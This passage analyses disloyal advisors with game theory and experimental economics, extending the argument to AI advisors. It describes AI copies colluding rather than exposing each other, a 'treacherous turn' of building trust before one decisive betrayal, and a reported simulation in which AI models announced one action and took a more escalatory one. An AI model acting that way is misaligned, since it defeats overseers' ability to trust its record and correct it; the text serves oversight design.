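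Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found what looks like the opposite, also in Italy. According to Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, audit firms there could serve three terms of three years and were most cautious in the third, when the client could no longer reappoint them. The hope of reappointment gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because their future income comes from the company they are supposed to check, but it gives a government's advisor a reason to be loyal, because the advisor is paid by the government it is supposed to serve. An advisor who expects to work for a contractor after leaving would have the worst incentives, with little left to lose at the ministry and a future employer to please.

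A government can avoid much of this drawback by moving advisors to other posts instead of ending their careers. All but one of the Argentine loan officers were still at the bank when the seven-year sample ended, so they still had careers to protect even as they lost individual clients. An official who moves from procurement to the transport ministry at the same pay still has future rents of about 19.

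Compulsory leave also preserves the horizon, because the advisor comes back, but it interrupts the work. In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar found that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments. The disruption was smaller when the bank could expect the absence, but surprise leave gives a fraudster less time to hide evidence.

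### More advisors, more chances of a disloyal one

The calculations so far have taken the advisor's aims as given, but each replacement could also bring in someone worse. Suppose 5 percent of candidates are disloyal and the government cannot tell which. Over the coming years, the advisor will have ten opportunities for a decisive defection. If one advisor serves throughout, the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If a different advisor is in place for each opportunity, the chance that all ten are loyal is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 40 percent.

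This assumes that the ten advisors are independent draws from the same pool, that loyal advisors stay loyal, and that a disloyal one takes the first decisive occasion and succeeds. It also assumes that nothing deters disloyal advisors, which is reasonable when the gain is far larger than anything they could lose.

Rotation does not change the expected number of occasions that fall to a disloyal advisor. If each advisor has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, the average is half an occasion out of ten, whether one advisor handles all ten or ten advisors handle one each. For ordinary theft, the expected loss is therefore the same, and rotation spreads it more evenly. But when the first betrayal is decisive, as when a state loses control of its army and power grid, further betrayals add no comparable loss. A single advisor is then safer, because at least one disloyal advisor is more likely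 among ten than with only one.

The assumption that loyal advisors stay loyal favors keeping the incumbent. Debt, resentment or a foreign intelligence service can turn an official who was loyal when hired. If a loyal incumbent has a 1 percent chance of turning before each of the nine later occasions, the risk from keeping one advisor rises from 5 to about 13 percent. It would reach 40 percent only if that chance were 5 percent, which would make incumbents no safer than new advisors.

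Rotation can still reduce the risk if a decisive defection takes a long time to prepare. Routing the army's communications through secretly controlled systems might take years of small recommendations that each have to look sensible. Suppose each advisor has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, and a disloyal advisor is certain to succeed with a long tenure but has only a 1 percent chance when serving just once. Ten short-term advisors then create a total risk of about 0.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for one long-term advisor. Rotation is safer in this example as long as a disloyal short-term advisor's chance of success is below about 10 percent.

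Rotating advisors works only if each handover removes what the predecessor built. If old passwords still work, or the contractors the predecessor chose remain in place, a disloyal successor can start from there. The government should also consider how much power the post carries on the first day. If a new advisor immediately gets control of the reserves or the grid, a disloyal one has little left to prepare, and frequent rotation mostly increases the chance of appointing one.

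### Replacing one AI advisor with another

Copies of an AI model have the same weights and therefore the same aims, so if one copy is disloyal, its replacement will be too. In the example, a government that uses ten copies in succession faces the same 5 percent risk as if it had used only one.

For the same reason, a copy of the outgoing model is a poor successor. The Argentine loan officers feared exposure because their successors had separate careers and could report problems without harming themselves. Two copies of a disloyal model may share a goal, in which case the second has no reason to expose the first. A copy whose goals concerned only itself might still expose its predecessor, but a government would be unwise to depend on that.

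Starting a fresh copy without its predecessor's memory limits what any one copy accumulates. But the files, software and permissions the old copy left behind also have to be removed, or a person has to check them. Otherwise the new copy could continue a plan from its predecessor's notes. Even without notes, it might continue the plan if it can work out what it would have done in the same position.

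A newer model from the same developer may have different aims, although it probably shares much of its training with the old one. A model from a different developer is more independent of the old one, but only partly, because developers use similar data and methods and could all make the same mistake.

The table compares two AI advisors that serve one after the other, each with a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. In the middle row, if one developer's system is disloyal, the chance that the other's is too rises to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate.

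| Second advisor | Chance that at least one of the two is disloyal | Chance that a loyal system follows a disloyal one |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 5% | 0% |
| Another developer's model, partly independent | 7.5% | 50% |
| Fully independent system | 9.75% | 95% |

A more independent second system is more likely to expose a disloyal predecessor, but it also adds more to the chance that the government will at some point have a disloyal advisor. Exposure is useful against small, repeated betrayals because the government has time to act on it, but it comes too late to stop a decisive defection on the first day. Against that kind of defection, rotation only adds risk.

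A government can get some of the benefit of rotation without most of the risk by having the second developer's system review the first system's files and past recommendations, but giving it no control over money or infrastructure. A disloyal reviewer could still hide what it finds or make false accusations, so a person would have to check its findings against the records.

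## How far the prospect of future trust restrains an advisor

A government that keeps its advisor in place can still threaten to stop trusting it. In the running example, the advisor would then lose future work worth 19. That figure assumes every period is alike, but a ministry may buy office furniture one month and replace the software that controls the power grid the next.

### Why reputation works in ordinary trade

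Game theorists usually study this kind of restraint with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. An advisor cooperates by giving honest advice, and the government cooperates by following the advice and paying well for it.

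Now suppose the government trusts the advisor until it catches a betrayal, and never again after that. An advisor that betrays it gets 5 instead of 3 this period, a gain of 2. In every later period it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. If δ is the discount factor, those later losses are worth 2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. The advisor does better by staying honest if

2 < 2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is above 0.5. At 0.95 the loss is 38, or 19 times the gain.

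With a margin that wide, reputation can keep people honest even if they are fairly impatient and some of their betrayals go unnoticed. Online markets come close to these conditions. A seller who never sends a parcel gains the price of one parcel, and the buyer knows within weeks that it has not arrived. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's first negative feedback turned weekly sales growth of 5 percent into a decline of 8 percent. If that decline continued, sales would halve in a little over eight weeks, which few sellers would risk for the price of one parcel.

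The same data suggest that sellers behave worse when they have little future business left to protect, like an advisor near the end of a term. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. However, a seller whose business is failing for other reasons might disappoint customers and then quit, so the pattern does not prove that sellers were cheating on purpose.

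### One decision with larger stakes

Suppose one period's payoffs are m times as large as usual. Betrayal in that period brings the advisor 5m instead of 3m, a gain of 2m. The later periods have not changed, so the loss is still 2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays only if

**m < δ ÷ (1 − δ).**

At a discount factor of 0.95, the advisor cooperates until one decision is 19 times as important as an ordinary one. At 0.99, the limit is 99 times. If the government catches and punishes a betrayal only with probability q, the limit is multiplied by q.

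| Discount factor | Largest m if q = 1 | Largest m if q = 0.8 | Largest m if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 15.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 79.2 | 29.7 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 799 | 300 |

More patience always raises the limit, but a limit remains at every discount factor below 1. To withstand a decision 1,000 times as important as usual, the advisor would need a discount factor above 0.999. That is hard to reach, because the discount factor also reflects the chance that the job ends for some unrelated reason, such as an election, a reorganization or a better product from another developer. If the advisor makes one recommendation a month and is otherwise perfectly patient, it would have to expect to keep the job for more than 80 years.

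The limit depends on the size of a decision relative to the ones that follow it, not on their absolute size. If every recommendation moves a billion, an advisor who betrays trust on one stands to lose influence over later decisions that are just as large, so m, the ratio of current to later stakes, is still 1. A finance ministry's advisor can therefore be as reliable as a village clerk. The danger comes from an exceptionally large decision followed by much smaller ones.

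If the ministers see such a decision coming, they can handle it without the advisor and go back to trusting it afterwards. If they rely on the advisor anyway, the problem can spread to earlier decisions. Suppose both sides know that the advisor will betray the government in period 50, ending all trust. In period 49 the advisor then has no future trust to lose, so it might as well defect then. The same is true of period 48, and so on back to the start. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, finds this kind of unraveling in a model of advice with a known last period, where the decision maker never consults the advisor. Real people do not usually reason back that far, but the argument is still a reason not to rely on a relationship whose end both sides can foresee.

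### What cartels do in a boom

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) shows that the temptation to cheat in a cartel varies with current stakes. The firms in the model keep prices high without a contract. If one firm undercuts the rest, it wins their customers today, and they retaliate by competing on price from then on. The cost of that retaliation depends on expected future demand, whereas the reward for cheating depends on current demand, so the temptation to cheat is often greatest in a boom.

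An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the algebra. If N equal firms share a market, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and gains N − 1 times its normal share of the profit. With 15 firms and a discount factor of 0.95, the gain is 14 times the firm's current profit, and the punishment costs it about 19 times its average profit. The cartel can therefore charge the full monopoly price only while profits are no more than about a third above average.

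In a stronger boom, the firms in the model all lower their prices before any of them cheats, until cheating is no longer profitable. This costs them some profit but keeps the cartel together. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the cement industry, where prices tended to move against the business cycle.

A government can do something similar by making its exceptional decisions smaller, but it has to do this alone because a disloyal advisor has no interest in helping. The model also assumes that a boom today doesn't predict demand tomorrow. If high demand lasted, the firms would have more future profit to lose, and the temptation would grow more slowly. Many of a government's largest decisions, such as selling the national telephone network, happen only once, so a large decision today doesn't give the advisor more to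 lose later.

### When a disloyal advisor cashes in

The advisor in these calculations stays honest because honesty serves its interests, and the ministers know what those interests are. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, looks at the harder case in which a principal is unsure of the advisor's motives. The advisor becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Declaring its good faith is not enough, since a disloyal advisor would do the same. The theory explains how people can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, and when an advisor does better by exploiting the trust it has earned.

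For a disloyal advisor, accurate advice is an investment. Suppose an opportunity worth 1,000 comes up in one period out of twenty, on average, and a betrayal of any size ends the relationship. Let W be what it is worth to the advisor to stay trusted and wait for that opportunity. Next period it arrives with probability 0.05, and otherwise the advisor waits again:

W = 0.95 × (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × W).

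This gives a W of about 487. The advisor will turn down every betrayal worth less than that, however easy it would be to get away with, and then take the 1,000. If it also earns a salary of 1 per period as long as the government trusts it, W rises only to about 497.

A more patient advisor refuses some bribes that a less patient one would accept. At a discount factor of 0.99, W is about 832, so the advisor would refuse a bribe of 800, but both advisors would still take the 1,000. Patience therefore protects the government from a disloyal advisor's middling betrayals but not from the largest one. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) reports that, in a laboratory version of this problem, telling the truth until the most important period and then lying earned more than the other tactics observed.

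Some people who exploit a reputation do it more than once. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient seller who deals with a long line of customers, each of whom buys at most once and can see how the seller treated earlier ones. The customers know that any seller would save money by cutting quality, but they don't know how much. A customer buys only if good quality is likely enough. For example, a customer who would lose four times as much from poor quality as they would gain from good quality buys only if the probability of good quality is at least 80 percent.

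In the equilibria that Pei constructs, sellers with high costs build a reputation, spend some of it by cutting quality, and then rebuild it with good work. So customers can reasonably go on trusting someone who cheats them now and then. This is a sensible way to choose a restaurant but a poor way to choose an advisor on the power grid, because the more damage a betrayal does, the rarer it has to be for trust to be worthwhile. If one betrayal does 999 times as much harm as honest service does good, the probability of honest service has to be at least 99.9 percent, and a government would need a very long history to distinguish 99.9 percent from 99 percent.

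### More reputation, more to steal

So far the exceptional decision has come from outside, as a boom does. In practice, an advisor's own success may bring it about, because ministers give larger tasks to advisors who did well on smaller ones. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this pattern in a model of AI agents that sell services to people and to each other. Many such agents operate on blockchains, where it is easy to create a new identity without revealing who is behind it. An agent that has cheated its customers can then return under a new name.

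In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its rating and the length of the record behind that rating. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to it. An honest agent earns a fee on that business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future rating. An agent that defects seizes a share of what customers currently entrust to it, then pays to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.

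A better reputation therefore has two opposite effects. It brings more future fees, which the agent would lose by defecting, and it puts more of other people's money within the agent's reach today. To find out which effect is larger, Gatta and colleagues take a limiting case in which an established reputation no longer changes with each job. Without any stake to forfeit, one more unit of business is then worth the fee ÷ (1 − δ) to an agent that stays honest forever. To an agent that defects now, it is worth the seizable share, once. Temptation grows with reputation when

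**seizable share × (1 − δ) > fee.**

In the baseline, the seizable share is 0.7 and the fee is 0.06. The two sides are equal when 1 − δ is 0.06 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.086, which gives a discount factor of about 0.914. A better reputation makes defection relatively more attractive below that discount factor and less attractive above it.

A growing temptation to defect may still be too small to act on. In the baseline case, an agent's volume of business, v, ranges from 0 to 1. Re-entry costs 0.05, and an agent that restarts has a volume of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 0.6v from staying honest and about 0.7v − 0.045 from defecting, so defecting is more profitable only when v is above about 0.45.

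| Business entrusted (v) | Value of staying honest | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.165 | Honesty |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.375 | Defection |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.655 | Defection |

The agent is honest while it is small and steals once it becomes successful, though its aims and patience have not changed. At a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v, and the agent does not defect at any volume. Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often clients arrive, so an agent with a job every hour is easier to discipline than one with a job every year. An agent that advises governments on their largest decisions is closer to the yearly case.

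The baseline also assumes that an agent's income rises with what customers entrust to it, but a government advisor usually earns a fixed salary. If the ministers put it in charge of a larger budget at the same pay, the fee on the additional business is zero, and the condition for growing temptation holds at any discount factor below 1. Each time the advisor's responsibilities grow without a matching increase in what it could lose, it therefore moves closer to the point where it would gain more from betrayal than from continued honest service.

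### Stakes and forced restarts

Gatta and colleagues also let the market require a stake from each agent, in proportion to the business it handles, and confiscate it if the agent defects. This works well in the limiting case. If the discount factor is 0.9 and locking up capital costs an agent 3 percent of the stake per period, a stake worth a tenth of the business is enough to make honesty the better choice at every volume up to the maximum. The stake works because it grows with the gain from defecting, but this means an agent that handles more business must be able to afford a larger stake.

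Stakes also impose a cost on honest agents by tying up their capital. If the cost per period is higher than 1 − δ, a larger stake can increase the temptation to defect for agents with a lot of business. In the limiting case, this never turns an honest agent into a defector as long as honest work stays profitable. But a larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to invest in quality, because additional business brings them less profit. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents defection.

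The restraint also depends on how cheating affects an agent's reputation. If the agent keeps its identity, the market may treat a theft like any other bad review. With a rating in which each new review has a weight of 1 percent, a theft would lower the rating by at most 1 percent and leave the long record intact. If the market instead forces the agent to start again under a new identity, both parts of its reputation fall almost to zero. In numerical solutions of the full model, forced restarts generally reduced the range of reputations at which defection is profitable. A government that keeps an advisor after a proven betrayal, with only a reprimand, makes the mistake of treating the betrayal like any other bad review.

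When agents can easily take on new identities, having to start over is a severe punishment only if newcomers get little work and need a long time to build up a record. If a disloyal agent can quickly win large contracts under a new name, losing the old one does it little harm.

The model leaves out much that would weaken deterrence. After every defection, the agent's reputation falls and it loses its stake, so q is effectively 1. The model has no random reviews, dishonest reviewers or agents that use several identities to praise themselves. The amount an agent can seize is always a share of its current business, which rules out an opportunity hundreds of times larger than anything it has handled before. The paper does not test the model on real market data.

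The model does not cover an AI advisor that works for many governments. Suppose twenty governments use copies of the same system, each relationship is worth 19 to it, and all twenty would drop it if it betrayed one of them. If the system cares about this income at all, it would lose 380 by betraying a single government. With q at 0.8, that loss would deter a betrayal that gains it up to 304, compared with about 15 if only one government used it. But the copies could also betray all twenty governments at once. The gain would then be twenty times as large and the loss still 380, so each government would be no safer than if it were the only client.

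### Failures that look like bad luck

A good record can also make betrayal harder to recognize. In Schottmüller's model, a decision maker repeatedly asks an advisor to recommend one of several options. One option suits the decision maker and one earns the advisor a bonus, and the two usually differ. Even a competent advisor sometimes recommends the wrong option by mistake, and the decision maker learns only whether the recommendation worked.

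An advisor whose competence is in doubt has to be careful, because the next failure may convince the decision maker to dismiss it. An advisor with an excellent record has more freedom to recommend the bonus option, because the decision maker will probably blame a bad result on bad luck. In the deterrence condition, a reputation for competence therefore reduces q. Schottmüller concludes that a decision maker gets the best advice from someone whose ability is still uncertain, and that the decision maker has to dismiss even a highly regarded advisor with some probability after a failure, because otherwise the advisor would always recommend the bonus option.

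Few ministers would find it easy to dismiss an official after one failure in thirty years. Dismissal would seem unjust, and it would be unjust if the official was honest. Ministers may worry less about treating an AI advisor unfairly, but they would still lose a system that usually gives better advice than the alternatives. An advisor that knows this can expect the ministers to forgive it.

### Lies that nobody can disprove

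Even an advisor that cares a great deal about its reputation only has to avoid betrayals that could damage it. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested whether people adjust their lies accordingly. In a laboratory in Lyon, half the participants played project managers and half played investors. In each of 27 rounds, a manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The manager told the investor how many stars there were, truthfully or not, and the investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then turned over one of the three cards. A star tripled the investor's tokens, and a blank card reduced them to 30. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

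A manager who falsely claimed three stars could be caught, because a blank card proved the lie, but one who falsely claimed two stars could not, since either card was consistent with the claim. In one version of the experiment, managers faced a new, randomly chosen investor in each round. In the other, they kept the same investor throughout and so had a reputation to protect.

| Outcome | Changing investors | Same investor |
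|---|---|---|
| Untrue announcements | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| Liars who told a detectable lie at least once | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Deniable lies, as a share of the occasions for them (liars only) | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Liars who told the truth about three stars and otherwise told only deniable lies | 8.6% | 47.4% |

Reputation reduced untrue announcements by about two-fifths. When managers had no stars, which meant the investor was certain to lose money, they admitted having none 57 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. But the improvement came almost entirely from a drop in detectable lies. The small fall in deniable lies could easily be due to chance, and many managers lied only when nobody could prove it.

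Managers had good reason to stick to lies that could not be proven. When a manager kept the same investor, only 16 percent of investors invested in the round after a proven lie, compared with 63 percent after an equally bad card that did not prove a lie. Managers who stuck to deniable lies earned an average of 203 tokens per round, compared with 172 for the other liars.

The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and the experiment was designed to make lying unusually tempting. The investors also had only one card per round as evidence, whereas a government can investigate. Still, the managers' choice closely resembles an advisor's. A government can check whether a supplier holds the certificate the advisor says it holds, but it cannot easily check a claim that the supplier is "probably the safest of the four", because one good or bad year would neither confirm nor refute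 it.

A government can make reputation a better safeguard by asking for claims that events could contradict. The ministers could require the advisor to give probabilities instead of a general endorsement: that the new software will be running by March, that it will cost less than 40 million, and that it will pass an outside security test. Even an honest advisor will get some forecasts wrong, so the ministers would have to judge it on a long series of them. They could do this for routine purchases, of which there are hundreds, but there may be only one decision about who controls the grid.

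## What a good record shows before a high-stakes decision

Suppose the advisor has made 100 recommendations on routine purchases and all of them turned out well. The ministers now want its advice on who should control the power grid. The record gives the advisor a reputation to protect, and it is also evidence about the advisor's aims. The strength of that evidence depends on what a disloyal advisor would have done in the same 100 cases.

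### What 100 good recommendations can show

Once the ministers settle on a starting probability, they can find the answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the chance that an advisor is disloyal is 5 percent, the figure used earlier, then a group of 1,000 advisors would have 50 disloyal members and 950 loyal ones. We assume for now that a loyal advisor's recommendations always turn out well.

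If a disloyal advisor slips on 2 percent of its recommendations, perhaps because it can't resist a small bribe, its chance of making 100 without a slip is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. About 7 of the 50 disloyal advisors would therefore have a clean record. The ministers' advisor is then one of 957 with a clean record, 7 of whom are disloyal, so the probability that it is disloyal has fallen from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent.

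If disloyal advisors imitate loyal ones perfectly until the key moment, all 50 of them have clean records too, and the probability of disloyalty is still 5 percent. Even a thousand good recommendations would not change it.

| How often a disloyal advisor slips | Chance of disloyalty after 100 good recommendations | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
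| 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Never, until the key moment | 5% | 5% |

The ministers see the same 100 good recommendations in every row, so they cannot tell from the record which row applies. They have to rely on their own beliefs about how patient and careful a disloyal advisor would be. If they think half of all disloyal advisors slip 2 percent of the time and the other half never slip, the record lowers the probability that their advisor is disloyal to 2.9 percent. No record, however long, could lower it below about 2.6 percent, because a good record cannot rule out a disloyal advisor who never slips.

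Loyal advisors also make mistakes. If they fail 1 percent of the time and disloyal advisors fail 3 percent of the time, 100 good recommendations again reduce the probability of disloyalty to about 0.7 percent, because the result depends on the gap between the two rates. But a disloyal advisor who is hiding a plan may take more care than a loyal one. If disloyal advisors never fail, while loyal ones fail 1 percent of the time, all 50 disloyal advisors will have a perfect record, but only about 348 of the 950 loyal ones will. The probability that an advisor with a perfect record is disloyal then rises from 5 percent to almost 13 percent. A perfect record usually isn't a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems.

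The difference between a 0.7 percent and a 5 percent chance that an advisor is disloyal matters most when a betrayal would do a great deal of damage. If a disloyal advisor would certainly use the grid decision to cause 10,000 units of damage, the expected loss is about 70 units at 0.7 percent and 500 at 5 percent.

### Liars who waited for the right moment

During the Second World War, the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. They kept it transmitting, and at first they sent accurate and important information. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the aim was to keep Moscow's trust until a lie would do the most damage. They designed an experiment in which waiting and then lying earned the most, to see how many people would use this strategy and how many would be deceived by it.

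The 417 participants, mostly Paris undergraduates, took part in 23 sessions between 2007 and 2019. In each of 20 periods, a sender learned whether the correct answer was 0 or 1 and sent a receiver a true or false message about it. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the correct answer, and found out at the end of the period whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

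In the ten baseline sessions, two of every ten senders were computers that always told the truth. The other eight were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the correct one. The software gave each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies, so that they lied about half the time overall. Receivers knew this average and knew about the computers, but didn't know what the human senders were paid for.

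If everyone reasoned perfectly, about 14 percent of human senders would tell the truth for four periods and first lie in the fifth. Early honesty costs these senders money, because receivers tend to believe them and profit at their expense. If most senders waited, receivers would expect a lie in the fifth period and stop believing them. In theory, the share of senders who wait is the one at which waiting pays no better than lying earlier.

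Twenty-eight percent of human senders waited to lie. Over the first five periods, they earned an average of 361 points, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

The receivers misused Bayes' rule. If human senders lied at random half the time, they would tell the truth four times in a row only once in 16 attempts. A sender with four truthful messages would then have an 80 percent chance of being a computer, and the chance of a lie in the next period would be 10 percent. But human senders did not lie at random. The 28 percent of them who waited until the fifth period to lie made up about 22 percent of all senders, slightly more than the computers did, so a little over half of the senders with perfect records lied in that period. Receivers who had seen only true messages chose numbers that implied, on average, a 29 percent chance of a lie.

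Among these receivers, 57 percent trusted the sender at least as much in each new period as in the one before, including the fifth. Another 24 percent grew more trusting for four periods and then became more cautious in the fifth. The rest followed neither pattern. The cautious group could expect to earn 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

Being deceived made people more careful. The participants played the 20-period game five times with changing partners. In the last two games, 30 percent of receivers who had already met a sender who waited and then lied were cautious in the key period, compared with 3 percent of the others. A government cannot learn this way from a decisive defection, because it would have no later chance to apply the lesson.

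Ettinger and Jehiel also ran three sessions in which the fifth period counted ten times as much as each other period, instead of five. The standard theory predicted that the share of senders who wait would rise from 14 percent to 18 percent. The observed share fell from 28 percent to 19 percent, which they treat as roughly stable. In their explanation, about a quarter of people reason carefully, and the rest assume that the other side behaves the same way in every period. Careful senders already wait when the key period counts five times as much, so a larger prize cannot make them more willing. The other senders see no link between their messages and the receiver's later trust, so they mix lies and truth at random whatever the prize. Most receivers consider how often people lie overall, but not when a lie would be most useful.

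The drop to 19 percent may have come from the minority who did pay attention. A period worth ten times as much is harder to overlook, and the share of cautious receivers rose to 30 percent, which made waiting less attractive. Three sessions are too few to be sure, but if this explanation is right, a larger prize does not necessarily produce more patient liars, because the people capable of waiting will do so for any prize that is large enough.

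Telling receivers what earned the human senders money helped, but only after the first two games. In those sessions, 19 percent of senders waited, and they earned much more than the others in the first two games but not noticeably more in the last three. Knowing an advisor's interests therefore seems to protect people once they have some experience.

In one variant, where the game ended with the fifth period and senders had no quota of lies, only 5 percent waited. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither theory accounts for this. The 28 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many disloyal advisors would wait in real life. The experiment also assigned people their conflicting interests, so it cannot show how common disloyalty is. It does show that ordinary people can find the tactic without coaching and that most of their targets do not expect it.

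### Raising the stakes step by step

A government could try to expose a disloyal advisor before the grid decision by giving it small tasks first and larger ones as it proves itself. Economists call this "starting small". *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They choose the stakes together, and either can betray the other at any time. According to *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), the earlier paper showed that two trustworthy partners can always build lasting cooperation by starting small, however suspicious they are at first.

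Hua and Watson's own model is closer to the government's position. In each period a principal decides how much to entrust to an agent, who either cooperates or betrays. Everyone's payoffs are proportional to the amount entrusted, and a betrayal ends the relationship. An untrustworthy agent will betray sooner or later, so the principal wants the betrayal to happen while the stakes are low. But an agent that expects much larger stakes soon would rather wait for them.

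A simplified version with the running example's discount factor of 0.95 shows how slowly the stakes have to rise. Suppose the advisor earns 1 per period for each unit of stakes if it is honest, and 50 per unit, once, if it betrays the government. Honest service forever at constant stakes is worth only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 per unit, so this advisor is untrustworthy. If the stakes grow by a factor g each period, waiting one period and then betraying is worth

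1 + 0.95 × 50 × g.

This is less than 50 only if g is below about 1.032, so the government can raise the stakes by at most about 3.2 percent per period if it wants the advisor to betray it now instead of later. At that rate, raising the stakes from 1 to 1,000 takes 223 periods, or more than 18 years with monthly decisions. Doubling the stakes every month takes only ten months, but the advisor will behave perfectly until the stakes reach 1,000.

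The stakes must rise even more slowly for more patient advisors. At a discount factor of 0.99, an advisor that gains 200 per unit from betrayal will wait if the stakes rise by more than about 0.5 percent per period. At that rate, the same climb takes around 1,370 periods, or 114 years of monthly decisions.

The ministers would also have to keep to the schedule. *Starting Small and Commitment* studies the most efficient ways to build a partnership and finds that trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. This contrasts with Watson's earlier result, which relied on a strict condition about renegotiation. A minister impressed by a year of good advice will be tempted to speed up the schedule, and an advisor that foresees this has another reason to behave well for that year.

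Experiments support starting with small stakes and raising them modestly. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports an experiment in which people played two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a fixed total stake divided differently between the rounds. Players earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. The paper's theory also predicts that once the second round becomes too large, cooperation in the first is increasingly likely to end in betrayal. When early stakes are low, a player risks little by testing a partner, but a partner who plans to defect later also gives up little by cooperating at first.

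Testing has drawbacks even when it works. In Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), *Building trust*, some players could raise their trust in a partner gradually, while others had to choose between full trust and none. A player who trusted nobody got 24 points. In the basic version, a player whose partner betrayed them got 20 points at the lowest level of trust and none at the highest, so a failed test lost them 4 points instead of 24. Yet the gradual approach raised the two sides' combined earnings only when betrayal was a serious risk and the gains from trust were relatively small. Otherwise it made no difference or reduced earnings, because most players would have trusted their partners anyway. A government that gives a loyal advisor only trivial work for years similarly loses the more useful work the advisor could have done.

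The untrustworthy partner in that experiment could gain 42 points by betraying someone at the lowest level of trust and 80 at the highest, less than twice as much. For the government's advisor, the last step may be fifty times larger than anything before it. The ministers could first let the advisor choose the operator of one region's grid, but an advisor that wants the national grid would choose a good operator for the region.

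Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show how rising stakes can postpone a betrayal without exposing the betrayer. In their model, the advisor's motives are known, but the decision-maker may have a hidden bias. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both sides leaves most of the stakes for later, which gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well in the meantime.

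In their two-decision case, if the bias is as large as the gap between the two possible right answers, the second decision carries 80 percent of the total stakes. If the advisor starts out 60 percent sure that the decision-maker is biased, a third of biased decision-makers reveal themselves at the first decision. The others behave well, so after a good first decision the probability of bias falls only to 50 percent. At the second decision, everyone who is still hiding a bias acts on it. Neither side wants the bias revealed earlier, since both benefit from the honest communication that the pretense allows.

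Trusting an advisor because of its good record may be worthwhile if the principal can survive a final betrayal, since it gets honest service until then. If the principal could lose everything in the last decision, that earlier service was worth little. Writers on AI safety call a system's switch from imitating loyalty to betrayal a "treacherous turn". Raising the stakes slowly still helps, because it shows whether the advisor is competent and exposes impatient advisors while the damage is small. But an advisor willing to wait for the last step will by then have the same record as a loyal one.

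### AI models when the stakes change

Researchers have recently tested whether AI models behave differently as stakes rise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model publicly announced what it would do and then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Payne ranked the actions on a scale up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

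Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

| Level of escalation | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An opponent that judged Claude by its low-stakes record would have expected it to keep its word about five times in six, but at the middle level of stakes Claude did so about once in four. The models could see their opponents' past behavior but did not adapt to this pattern.

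Payne interprets the early honesty as a deliberate way of building trust. The figures fit that reading, but they would also fit a model that had no such plan and escalated further than it had announced once a crisis became serious. In both cases, the model's conduct at low stakes is a bad guide to its conduct at high stakes.

In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other two models. When there was a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games, and the median of the highest level it reached in a game rose from 175 to 900.

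In one game with a deadline at turn 20, GPT-5.2 announced an escalation on turn 18 and then did much less. On turn 19 it announced a broad nuclear campaign and this time followed through, and the simulation's rule for random accidents turned the campaign into all-out war. Its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had just predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 so often failed to carry out its threats. A record can therefore mislead even when nobody intends it to, because behavior changes with circumstances.

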